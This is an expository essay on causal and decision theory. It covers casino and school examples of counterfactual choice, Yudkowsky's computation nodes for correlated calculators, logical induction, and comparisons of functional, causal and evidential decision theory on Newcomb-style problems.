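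| Situation | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Gambler's natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | 10% | 50% | Machine 1 |
| Sober, blinking | 50% | 10% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, no blinking | 40% | 20% | Machine 2 |
| Drunk, blinking | 20% | 40% | Machine 1 |

Gamblers who follow their habits win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of 30%, so inspectors pay random gamblers to play machines chosen at random. Each machine then pays out 30% of the time, and the casino passes the inspection.

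P(win | machine) is 0.15 for both machines and P(win | do(machine)) is 0.30 for both, so neither quantity gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. But gamblers who are about to play machine 1 are either sober when the machines aren't blinking or drunk when they are. Machine 2 pays out 50% of the time in the first situation and 40% in the second, an average of 45%. Likewise, gamblers who are about to play machine 2 would win an average of 45% of the time on machine 1. Every gambler should therefore switch to the other machine.

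Bareinboim and colleagues express this advice with a counterfactual. Let X be the machine a gambler is about to play and Y_a the result she would get on machine a. She should choose the a that maximises

E(Y_a | X = x)

where x is her actual inclination. When a and x are the same, ordinary records of gamblers following their habits supply the value, 0.15. When they differ, no gambler on the casino floor supplies it, because nobody there goes against her inclination. With two machines, the inspectors' data fill the gap. Half the gamblers sent to machine 2 would have played it anyway and win 15% of the time. If the other half win at rate q, then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q = 0.30, so q = 0.45.

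With three machines, the same equation would contain two unknown rates. Unless the causal graph supplies more information, experimenters need a different design, which Bareinboim and colleagues call intention-specific randomisation. The experimenters stop each gambler just before she plays, record her intention, and randomise separately within each group of gamblers with the same intention.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that ignored inclinations did no better than chance. On average, it won about 150 fewer times than a player who could see the hidden factors. Letting the algorithm use the inclination cut this shortfall to 11, and adding the records of habitual play cut it to about 1. The algorithms that used the inclination learned quickly in part because it was always available and always identified the better machine.

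The three approaches disagree under a second payout table. Habitual players win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while randomly assigned players win 35% and 37.5% of the time. Without information about the gambler's inclination, EDT chooses machine 1 and CDT chooses machine 2. Going against one's inclination is better than either choice, with an average win rate of 45%. Gamblers inclined to machine 1 win 60% of the time on machine 2, and those inclined to machine 2 win 30% of the time on machine 1.

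These results do not refute CDT. The inclination comes before the act, so a causal theorist can represent it as a separate variable and use P(win | do(machine), inclination). An evidential theorist can also condition on the inclination, which blocks the back-door path just as conditioning on the craving did. Both theorists then recommend going against the inclination. But the evidential theorist still faces the tickle defence's other problem. If nobody in a population goes against their inclination, she can't learn from that population what happens to people who do.

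### Two schools and a change of mind

In 2013 Pearl published a puzzle about free will and regret that uses the same arithmetic. Half the students randomly assigned to each of two schools, A and B, failed the state exam, but every student who chose their own school failed. Joe is about to choose A. Half the students randomly assigned to B would have chosen it anyway and were bound to fail, so the half who passed must be those who would have chosen A. Joe should therefore switch to B.

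But if Joe decides on B, he seems to join the students who chose B, all of whom failed but would have passed at A. He could keep changing his mind forever, or toss a coin.

Pearl answers that the data describe students who chose without knowing the results. Someone who takes the results seriously is choosing differently from them, so the data may not apply to his second thoughts. Pearl says that Joe should switch when he is about to choose A, but that the data cannot show whether he should switch again after realising how futile his choices seem. If Joe ignores the data because he thinks he is special, and the other students thought the same, he is still one of them and will fail.

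Knowing why the students failed would help Joe decide. Pearl suggests that school A might neglect mathematics and school B history, while the exam requires both. Students who choose the school that suits their strengths would then never improve in their weaker subject. If so, Joe's first preference shows that he is strong in history, and changing his mind does not make him strong in mathematics, so he should switch schools once and not switch back. The casino case is similar, because reconsidering does not make a gambler sober or stop the machines from blinking. In both cases the agent should condition on the inclination she had before she saw the data, because the data are about that inclination.

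### Personal decision theory

The gambler uses one fact about herself to improve her forecast. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) considers an agent who knows everything relevant about herself. In structural equations, the error terms fix the value of every variable, so Sjölander proposes defining an agent as one setting ε of all the error terms. The probability distribution over those settings describes the population.

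He adds two variables to the graph. D is the decision theory the agent follows, and M is the agent's model of the situation, which may be wrong. Many writers call an agent's probabilities subjective without saying how they relate to the facts. With M in the graph, one can distinguish a bad decision theory from a good one applied to false beliefs.

Sjölander defines EDT and CDT as maximising what M gives for the population averages E(U | A = a) and E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility an agent would get if someone set her act to a. His personal decision theory (PDT) instead maximises

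E(U(a, ε) | ε; M)

which is the agent's estimate of what act a would bring her in particular. He sees little point in separate causal and evidential versions of PDT. Once ε is fixed, an act has the same result whether the agent chooses it or someone imposes it.

To compare the theories, he imagines a policy-maker who can decide, perhaps through education, which theory everybody follows. The measure of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone's D were set to d. He proves that PDT does at least as well as any other theory by this measure under two assumptions:

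1. Each agent's model is correct about the quantity her theory uses.
2. The decision theory affects utility only through the act.

Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that recommends the same act to everyone, including EDT. In the smoking lesion example, EDT agents with accurate population figures all abstain. They expect a utility of −18 but average −30, while CDT agents all smoke and average −20. The first assumption requires a population in which people act differently from one another. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and E(U | smoke) would be undefined.

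PDT does better than CDT when people respond differently to the same act. Suppose 70% of people have a good life only if they smoke and 30% only if they abstain. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and 70% have a good life, whereas if they follow PDT, each person does what suits her and everyone has a good life.

The optimality result is less impressive than it sounds, because the first assumption gives PDT agents far more knowledge than other agents have. A correct model of U(a, ε) leaves no uncertainty about what each act would bring. In the original casino, a CDT agent who ignores her inclination wins 30% of the time, and one who uses it wins 45%. A PDT agent would have the advantage of knowing in advance whether each machine was about to pay. If the two machines' results are independent, at least one pays 53.5% of the time, and she would win every time this happens.

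Sjölander suspects that some authors already take CDT to be about the individual agent's utility, though he found no clear statement of this. Lewis's version comes close to this reading, since its hypotheses are about how the things the individual agent cares about depend on her acts. When an agent has only partial knowledge of herself, PDT looks much like CDT conditioned on that knowledge.

### Newcomb's problem for a policy-maker

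In Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory, D, has an arrow to the prediction and a path to the act. The predictor might detect D from the agent's eye movements or neural activity. It may also use background facts such as age and education, which can influence both D and the prediction. There is no arrow between the act and the prediction.

CDT and PDT agents take both boxes. EDT agents take one, provided the prediction is sufficiently correlated with the act. Let x be the small sum, z the large one, and Δ the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The switch gains x for each agent and costs zΔ on average, so CDT does better by the policy-maker's measure exactly when

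Δ < x/z

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for 99% of CDT agents and 1% of EDT agents, Δ is 0.98, and EDT agents average $990,000 while CDT agents average $11,000. If it uses only age and education, Δ is zero, and CDT agents average $1,000 more. The predictor could still have an excellent record in that case, because age and education might be good guides to which theory people happen to hold. The policy-maker therefore can't infer which theory to promote from a record of correct predictions.

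When Δ is above zero, the decision theory affects the money other than through the act, so the second assumption fails and PDT is no longer guaranteed to be best. A theory on which agents randomise can even do better than all three. For example, suppose the predictor can detect an agent's probability of taking both boxes but not the outcome of her coin toss, and fills the opaque box whenever that probability is below one half. Agents who take both boxes with probability 49% then average $1,000,490.

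A causal theorist can accept all of these figures for the policy-maker, who acts before the prediction, but deny that they apply to the agent in front of the boxes, as with the figures for setting the agent's disposition. Sjölander's measure would settle the agent's choice only if she had a reason to evaluate her act as though she were setting D.

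## Two machines running the same computation

The predictor in Sjölander's graph reads physical signs of how an agent decides, such as her eye movements. A predictor could also run a copy of the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky argues that ordinary causal graphs cannot represent this second connection, because two machines running the same computation stay correlated even for someone who has inspected both completely. He uses calculators as his example because they have no motives or habits to complicate the argument.

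### The two calculators

One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday each will display the result of 678 × 987, and no signal could travel between them in time for one to affect the other. Beforehand, you inspect both transistor by transistor and satisfy yourself that each works and will multiply these two numbers. You don't work out the answer yourself. A trustworthy source tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you have no idea which.

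The calculators came from the same factory, so the graph of physical causes is:

- factory → Mongolian calculator
- factory → Neptunian calculator
- Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display
- Neptunian calculator → Neptunian display

The only path between the displays runs through the initial states of the two calculators. You know those states, which blocks the path, so the Markov condition makes the displays independent. As far as you can tell, each display has a 50% chance of showing 669,186, so the graph gives every combination a probability of 0.25.

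| Mongolia | Neptune | Graph of physical causes | Sensible expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 0.25 | 0 |

According to the graph, a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is worth $25. The ticket is actually worthless, and Yudkowsky remarks that you would not pay 10 cents for it. Using the graph also leads people to reject good bets. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. One of these must happen, so the buyer is certain to make 10 cents. According to the graph, the ticket has a 75% chance of paying and is worth about $1.58, so someone relying on the graph would turn it down.

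A bookmaker could combine such errors into a sure loss for you. For $25 each, he sells you a ticket that pays $100 on each mismatch and buys from you a ticket that pays $100 on each match. The ticket prices cancel out, neither mismatch ticket pays, and you owe him $100 on whichever match occurs. He can do this without knowing the product, as long as he knows that the two calculators will agree, which you know too.

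### Why the factory does not help

Adding the envelope as a common cause repaired the graph in the dice example. The factory is also a common cause, and it is already in the graph. But it influences the displays only through the calculators, which you have inspected, so knowing its history gives you no further information about what the displays show.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a shorter version of Yudkowsky's argument, compares a pair of envelopes with a pair of calculators. If two envelopes containing copies of one letter are sent to Mars and Venus, reading the letter before they leave removes the correlation between them. But if two calculators that will multiply 123 by 456 make the same journey, you can still infer what the one on Mars will show from seeing 56,088 on Venus, however closely you examined them before they left. This is because you have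 all the relevant physical facts about the calculators but don't know what they imply, whereas with the envelopes you lacked a physical fact until you read the letter.

Other physical repairs to the graph also fail. An arrow between the displays would represent a faster-than-light influence. A more detailed description of the machines, the natural reply to Cartwright's chemical factory, adds nothing once you have checked every transistor.

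This does not contradict the theorem that derives the Markov condition from independent errors, which concerns probabilities that come from structural equations. For a working calculator in a known state, the equation gives one number with probability 1. Your 50% does not come from that equation, because you haven't evaluated it. This resembles the case of Stern's two weather forecasters, whose forecasts satisfied the Markov condition separately but not when averaged. Here the two hypotheses are that both displays will show 669,186 and that both will show 669,168. The displays are trivially independent under each hypothesis and perfectly correlated in the average. Unlike in Stern's case, one of the hypotheses is mathematically impossible.

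### Logical omniscience

A reasoner is logically omniscient if she knows everything that follows from her beliefs. After inspecting the calculators, such a reasoner would be certain what each one displays. She would assign probability 1 to each showing 669,186, and probability 1 to both showing it. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the displays would be independent, and she would see no violation of the Markov condition.

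Standard probability theory assumes reasoners of this kind. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Every truth of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, in the sense that it cannot consistently be false while 1 + 1 = 2 is true. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this problem back at least to work by Good in 1950.

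Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons for not knowing what a computer will output. You might not know its input, perhaps because a coin toss determined it, in which case you have to look at the coin. Or you might know the program and the input but not have worked out the result, in which case thinking is enough. With the calculators, a little thinking is enough to rule out 669,168, since 8 × 7 = 56 and the product of 678 and 987 must therefore end in 6. Your probabilities for both displays then change together, although you have observed nothing new about either.

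Some statisticians would refuse to give 678 × 987 = 669,186 any probability other than 0 or 1, because the product is a fixed number. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll already written down in an envelope is just as fixed. He would also make the objector choose between two gambles. In the first, the objector dies if the product is 669,186. In the second, the objector dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so the chance of dying is 15/16. An objector who prefers the first gamble is less than 15/16 sure that the product is 669,186, and further choices of this kind would narrow the objector's probability to about 50%.

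This is a good argument that an agent who must bet needs something like a probability for the product. Yudkowsky also appeals to the traditional argument that anyone whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But here that argument would count against anyone who isn't logically omniscient, because, as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that you don't can always arrange such bets. A bookmaker who has done the multiplication can sell you a 50-cent ticket on 669,168 and be certain of keeping your money. The bets on mismatched displays are a more serious problem, since the bookmaker wins them without knowing anything that you don't.

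### A variable for the answer

Yudkowsky's repair is to add a computation node, a variable that stands for the unknown output of a fixed computation. With "product" as the node for 678 × 987, his equations are:

- factory = f₁(U₁)
- Mongolian calculator = f₂(factory)
- Neptunian calculator = f₃(factory)
- product = f₄(U₄)
- Mongolian display = f₅(product, Mongolian calculator)
- Neptunian display = f₆(product, Neptunian calculator)

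The error term U₄ represents your ignorance of the arithmetic and is independent of U₁. Inspecting the calculators no longer blocks every path between the displays, because the fork through "product" remains open. If the product is equally likely to be either number, the graph gives each matching pair of displays a probability of 0.5 and each mismatched pair a probability of zero. The state of each calculator still matters, because a calculator that is broken or about to do a different sum would not display the product.

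The node also works when the hardware is faulty. Suppose radiation makes each calculator show the wrong one of the two numbers 1% of the time, independently of the other calculator. The probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is then 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the $100 ticket is worth 99 cents. Seeing 669,186 in Mongolia raises its probability on Neptune from 50% to about 98%. But if you have already worked out that the product is 669,186, the probability that Neptune shows it is 99% whatever Mongolia shows. The product and the calculators' states together screen off the displays from each other, as the Markov condition requires.

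You can never observe the node itself, so you learn its value from a physical process that the node has an arrow to, such as a pocket calculator, a pencil calculation or your own mental arithmetic. Yudkowsky recommends treating the outputs of all abstract computations this way.

### What the new arrows mean

The graph shows a number as a cause of what both machines display. Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about computations behaves like uncertainty about a cause, with the same patterns of dependence and screening off, not that computations exist outside the physical world and act on it. He points out that fundamental physics has no object called a calculator either, yet a graph with a node for one still makes good predictions.

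So the arrows out of "product" do not stand for causal influence in the ordinary sense, and the graph mixes two kinds of arrow. But part of the causal reading still holds. If somebody paints a number on the Mongolian screen, you learn nothing about 678 × 987 or the Neptunian display. Graph surgery gives this result because it deletes the arrow from the product to the Mongolian display. A chain from the Mongolian display to the product to the Neptunian display would fit the same correlations, but it would imply that painting the Mongolian screen changes the Neptunian one.

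The rest of the causal reading cannot be tested this way. To check that the product influences the displays, an experimenter would have to change the product, but 678 × 987 cannot equal any other number. Functional decision theory nevertheless requires an agent to imagine such a change in the output of her own decision procedure.

### Which processes share a node

A node must stand for a computation, not an algorithm. In Yudkowsky's usage, an algorithm is a template whose output can vary with its input, such as "multiply by 987". Supplying the input 678 turns it into a computation, which has a single fixed output. If one node stood for "multiply by 987", and one calculator received 678 while the other received 679, the node would need two values at once. Likewise, two agents with the same method of deciding share a node only if the method receives the same input. The twin prisoner's dilemma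 stipulates that both twins receive the same input.

It is less clear how alike two processes must be. In a reply to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Gary Drescher refers to all the places where a computation is "approximately physically instantiated", which leaves open how rough the approximation may be. A calculator that multiplies 987 by 678 may go through different steps from one that multiplies 678 by 987, but their displays will match. For forecasting, then, the two calculators should share a node even if their steps differ.

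People are harder to classify. Suppose two clerks do the multiplication on paper, and each has a 10% chance of making a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the existing node is enough, with an error term for each clerk. But if both learned the same faulty way of carrying digits, their answers remain correlated even after you know the correct product, and the Markov condition fails again. The modeller then needs another node for the result of the faulty method. To draw the right graph, she has to know what procedure each clerk actually follows.

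The calculator example suggests a test. If learning about two people's upbringing and habits removes the correlation between their choices, the correlation came from an ordinary common cause. If it would remain even after we inspected both people completely, they share a computation. The distinction is clear, but nobody can inspect a person that thoroughly, so a prisoner can seldom use the test to find out whether he shares a computation with the stranger in the next cell.

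### Probabilities for mathematical facts

The node needs a probability distribution, and Yudkowsky does not specify how to find one. For the time being, he suggests asking a human mathematician. Garrabrant and colleagues later offered a general theory called logical induction.

In the theory of logical induction, a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%. A slow theorem prover publishes new theorems every day. Traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders, and their daily running time can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

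This requirement rules out many kinds of persistent mispricing. If the market kept pricing "the product is 669,186" and "the product is 669,168" at 40 and 50 cents in cases where one of the two had to be true, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and collect a dollar every time. If the market kept pricing claims that a late digit of π is a 7 well away from 10 cents, and no efficient method could predict those digits, a trader could profit from the long-run frequency of 7s. A trader can also exploit a price difference between two equivalent sentences by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, without knowing whether they are true. The market therefore learns that two equivalent programs will agree, often long before anyone could run them, and this is the kind of correlation the calculator graph needed.

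Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can produce such prices. Traders must vary their orders continuously as prices change, which guarantees that every trader has some prices at which it makes no trades. The procedure merges a growing number of traders into one and chooses prices that leave the merged trader with nothing to gain. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market paying only when a proof appeared would measure provability instead of truth. Logical induction avoids this by valuing each trader's holdings in every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. A sentence can then have a sensible price even if neither it nor its negation has a proof.

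The theory of logical induction shows that uncertainty about mathematics can obey systematic rules, but it would not help you price a ticket before Tuesday, because its guarantees concern the long run and allow bad prices on any particular sum in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as abysmal, and the procedure cannot prioritize the facts that matter to a decision. They also leave unclear how well a logical inductor handles questions about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true, which is the kind of question an agent asks when it imagines a different output for a fixed computation.

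### Computations that depend on one another

In Yudkowsky's graph, the computation node has no parents and influences physical events. This works for a single sum, but different computations can be related to each other.

Suppose that the calculator on Neptune will multiply 678 by 988 instead of 987. Its answer will be 678 more than the Mongolian one, so it will show 669,864 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186, and 669,846 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669,168. If each computation has its own parentless node, the Markov condition makes these nodes independent, as it did the displays earlier, and the graph again gives a probability of 0.25 to each impossible combination.

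The modeller can easily restore the correlation by drawing an arrow from the first product to the second, drawing one from the second to the first, or giving both a common parent. All three graphs fit the probabilities equally well, and the usual ways of choosing between them don't work, because neither product comes first and nobody can change either. The choice doesn't affect forecasts, but it does affect surgery, because setting the first product to a false value changes the second only in the graph where the arrow runs from the first to the second.

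A logical inductor would supply joint probabilities for the two products but no direction for the arrow. A reasoner also has less evidence for a graph as she learns more. Once she knows both products, each has probability 1 and no dependence remains from which to infer a graph, so any such graph describes what someone knows at a particular stage of her thinking. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* concedes that uncertainty about computations takes the problem far beyond the networks that known algorithms could learn, and relies on people to draw the graph. People can do this for two calculators doing the same calculation, but there is no agreed procedure for two agents whose reasoning overlaps only in part.

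### Description length in place of probability

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, connect causal graphs to computation in another way. They want to infer causes from single objects, such as two suspiciously similar texts, where there is no repeated sample from which to estimate probabilities. They therefore measure dependence by length of description. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The information that two strings share is

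I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together.

The algorithmic Markov condition requires each string to share no information with its non-descendants, given the shortest description of its parents. Equivalently, the length of the shortest description of all the strings together equals the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each string given its parents. These equalities hold up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. Janzing and Schölkopf prove the condition much as Pearl proved the original. They replace each structural equation with a short program that computes a string from its parents and an extra input, where the extra inputs share no information with one another.

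Suppose two people write down the same 1,000 binary digits. If the digits look like coin tosses and have no shorter description, the two strings share about 1,000 bits of information, and one person must have copied the other or both must have used a common source. We could not draw this conclusion from a single pair of strings using ordinary statistics, since a distribution that puts all its weight on that pair makes them independent. But if the digits are the first 1,000 of π, a short program produces them, so the strings share very little information, and Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that the match could be a coincidence.

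The same reasoning applies to two calculators. The algorithmic Markov condition ignores constants, so it has little bearing on a number as short as 669,186, which takes only 20 bits to write down. Suppose instead that both machines will display the first million binary digits of π. The two displays share almost no algorithmic information even before you inspect the machines. Once you have inspected them, a short program can produce either display by simulating its calculator, so knowing the other display cannot shorten the description any further. The condition therefore holds in the graph of physical causes, and no computation node is needed.

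This doesn't help anyone who has to bet. Even if you haven't computed the digits, you should be sure that the displays will match, and you can learn a million digits of one by reading the other. The two approaches disagree because K(x) measures a program's length but not its running time. In effect, the algorithmic condition describes a reasoner with unlimited time, who is in the same position as the logically omniscient reasoner. The condition is a test of whether a shared history is needed to explain the similarity between two objects, and none is needed when the output is easy to describe.

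Janzing and Schölkopf also discuss a version of complexity that counts only programs that finish within a set number of steps. If that limit is too low for the calculation, the Mongolian display could again shorten the description of the Neptunian one, even given the states of both calculators. The violation would then return, and something like Yudkowsky's node would be needed again. A limit on running time would also make complexity computable, unlike K(x). But the mathematics becomes harder, because the information that x gives about y may no longer equal the information that y gives about x. Janzing and Schölkopf left a causal theory based on this version of complexity to future work.

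## Intervening on the output of a computation

The two calculators needed a shared node because both were calculating the same product. An agent's decision is also the result of a calculation, and a twin or a careful predictor may be calculating the same result. Timeless decision theory (TDT) therefore includes a computation node for the agent's decision, and she compares her options by setting that node instead of her physical act. Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps this idea and expresses it as a formula.

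### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent as carrying out a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. Let F(x) be the node for the function's output when she has observed x. The expected utility of an act a is then

EU(a) = Σ_y P(y | do(F(x) = a)) × U(y)

FDT intervenes with do(F(x) = a), whereas CDT intervenes with do(a) and conditions on the observation x. In FDT, the observation only determines which node the agent sets. Her graph must contain a node for the output of the calculation she is doing, but this is not circular, because she can name the output without knowing its value.

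Intervening on F(x) changes everything downstream of it, including what the agent's twin does and what a predictor who models the agent expects. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Ordinary causal influence is one kind of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. A coincidental similarity does not count as subjunctive dependence. If that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

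In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is downstream of her function, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, the same as when she sets her disposition. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion determines whether she likes smoking, and so which of two functions she runs. Setting the output of the smoking-lover's function doesn't change the probability p of the lesion, so smoking has the higher expected value, by p × $1,000. This calculation requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the set-up is badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it.

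### Cooperating with a twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose you set your own act and leave your twin's chance of cooperating at q. The expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q
- defect: 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4q + 1

Defecting is better by q + 1, whatever q is, so CDT defects. FDT uses a graph in which the program's output is a single node with arrows to your act and your twin's. Setting the output to "cooperate" gives 3 and setting it to "defect" gives 1. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that you control your algorithm's output and, because your twin runs the same algorithm, you control your twin's output too.

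A causal theorist will object that defecting dominates. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of imagining a different act has its own notion of dominance. CDT's notion compares the acts with q held fixed, which means imagining two copies of a program giving different answers. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats dominance as a neutral standard, but it gives no reason to let q vary.

Cooperating can be better even if the twin doesn't always match the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs above, setting the output to "cooperate" gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and setting it to "defect" gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Cooperating is better as long as the two match more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time.

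*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a version with three copies of a deterministic agent. Each may press a button at a cost of $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. A CDT agent expects the other two copies to act alike. If both press, her own press adds nothing, and if neither does, her press isn't enough. So none of the copies press, and they get nothing. Setting the shared output to "press" yields $997. One reader replied that a CDT agent will press if she thinks there is even a small chance that the other two will act differently from each other, since her press might then be the second. The example therefore depends on her being nearly certain that they match.

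Yudkowsky and Soares use a variant of the appointment with Death to argue that CDT's flaw is more serious than people generally recognise. In this variant, Death predicts the agent perfectly, and someone offers to sell her, for $1, a coin whose tosses Death cannot predict. If she uses the coin to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival, which she values at $1,000,000. But CDT holds Death's location fixed while she imagines changing her own. One of the two cities then seems to offer at least a 50% chance without the coin, so she declines it, even though she knows that she will certainly die without it.

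### Graphs with a rule for every variable

MacDermott and colleagues show all three theories on one kind of graph. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is a decision rule, which assigns an act to each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule takes the place of the agent's disposition:

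- decision rule → act
- decision rule → prediction rule
- prediction rule → prediction
- act → money
- prediction → money

| Theory | Operation | Effect in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | The act is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction |
| CDT | Set the act | The arrow from the rule to the act disappears, and the prediction stays as it was |
| FDT | Set the decision rule | The act and the prediction both change |

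EDT and CDT also condition on whatever the agent has observed, but FDT does not. Yudkowsky and Soares set the output for one observation at a time, whereas this version of FDT sets the whole rule. They say they also prefer whole rules, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

### Choosing after seeing the money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing it. Four decision rules are possible. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

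| If the million is there | If it is missing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

FDT picks the first rule, so an agent who can see the million leaves the thousand behind. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have found the million missing. EDT and CDT condition on what she sees, so they tell her to take both. (A sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' paper has CDT taking one box here, an evident slip, since their formula and their summary table both give two.)

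Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and she values her life at $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. If her rule is to pay, she loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. If her rule is not to pay, she loses $990,000 on average. But an agent who follows EDT or CDT won't pay once she is in the city, because paying would leave her $1,000 poorer. She can foresee this, so she can't honestly promise to pay.

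Many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the difference, because the hitchhiker story includes a vivid death and a benefactor to betray. This makes the hitchhiker case weaker evidence for FDT, since people who think she should pay may just think she should keep a promise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give more general arguments for FDT. EDT and CDT agents who knew that they would face the transparent boxes would bind themselves in advance to take only one, and FDT agents act as if they had done so. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, which is odd because a rational agent should never expect to lose by learning something. Finally, FDT agents end up richer. Some causal theorists accept the first point but deny that it shows a fault. According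 to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce and Simon Burgess hold that a rational agent can have reason to bind herself today against doing what will be rational tomorrow.

### Two changes in one theory

MacDermott and colleagues separate two ways in which FDT departs from CDT. The first is updatelessness, which means choosing a decision rule without conditioning on what one has observed. Choosing a rule while still conditioning isn't enough. If the agent in front of the transparent boxes compared rules but took it as given that the million was there, every rule that takes both boxes in that case would be worth $1,001,000. The second is that FDT uses logical arrows, which run from a computation to whatever depends on its output, alongside ordinary causal ones.

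Updatelessness alone is enough for one-boxing with transparent boxes. The predictor examined the agent, so the agent's decision rule physically influenced the prediction. An agent who sets the rule in an ordinary causal graph gets the payoffs in the table above and takes one box.

With twins, updatelessness makes no difference, because neither twin observes anything relevant before choosing. The result depends on what setting your decision rule means. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, both players' rules come from the same source code, which a computer translates into a working program for each of them. If setting your rule means tampering with your own translated program, your twin's program doesn't change, and defecting is better by q + 1. The other reading, the only one that uses a logical arrow, is that you change what the source code translates into everywhere. Both programs then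 change, and cooperating gives 3 instead of 1.

Either change can occur without the other, and EDT has an updateless version too. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
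| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The scheme simplifies an earlier one by Scott Garrabrant, which also included the question of whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues drop that as a separate question because it seems to make no difference to an evidential theorist, who treats her own choice as evidence about similar agents either way.

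Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case that requires both changes. A researcher has a copy of an AI system's original source code and can work out what it would do. He also has a computer virus that will cost the system and himself $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident of payment. A system using CDT pays once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. A system using updateless CDT also pays, because the copy is causally separate from the running system, so nothing the system decides now can change what the copy does. If the graph includes a logical arrow to the copy, the system's best rule is to refuse, so the researcher never releases the virus.

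The six theories also need different kinds of knowledge. For updateless CDT, an agent could in principle learn what it needs to know from an experiment that randomly assigns decision rules to people. Nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a computation everywhere at once, which MacDermott and colleagues call FDT's epistemic problem. Updateless EDT avoids this problem by conditioning on the decision rule, which requires only ordinary correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

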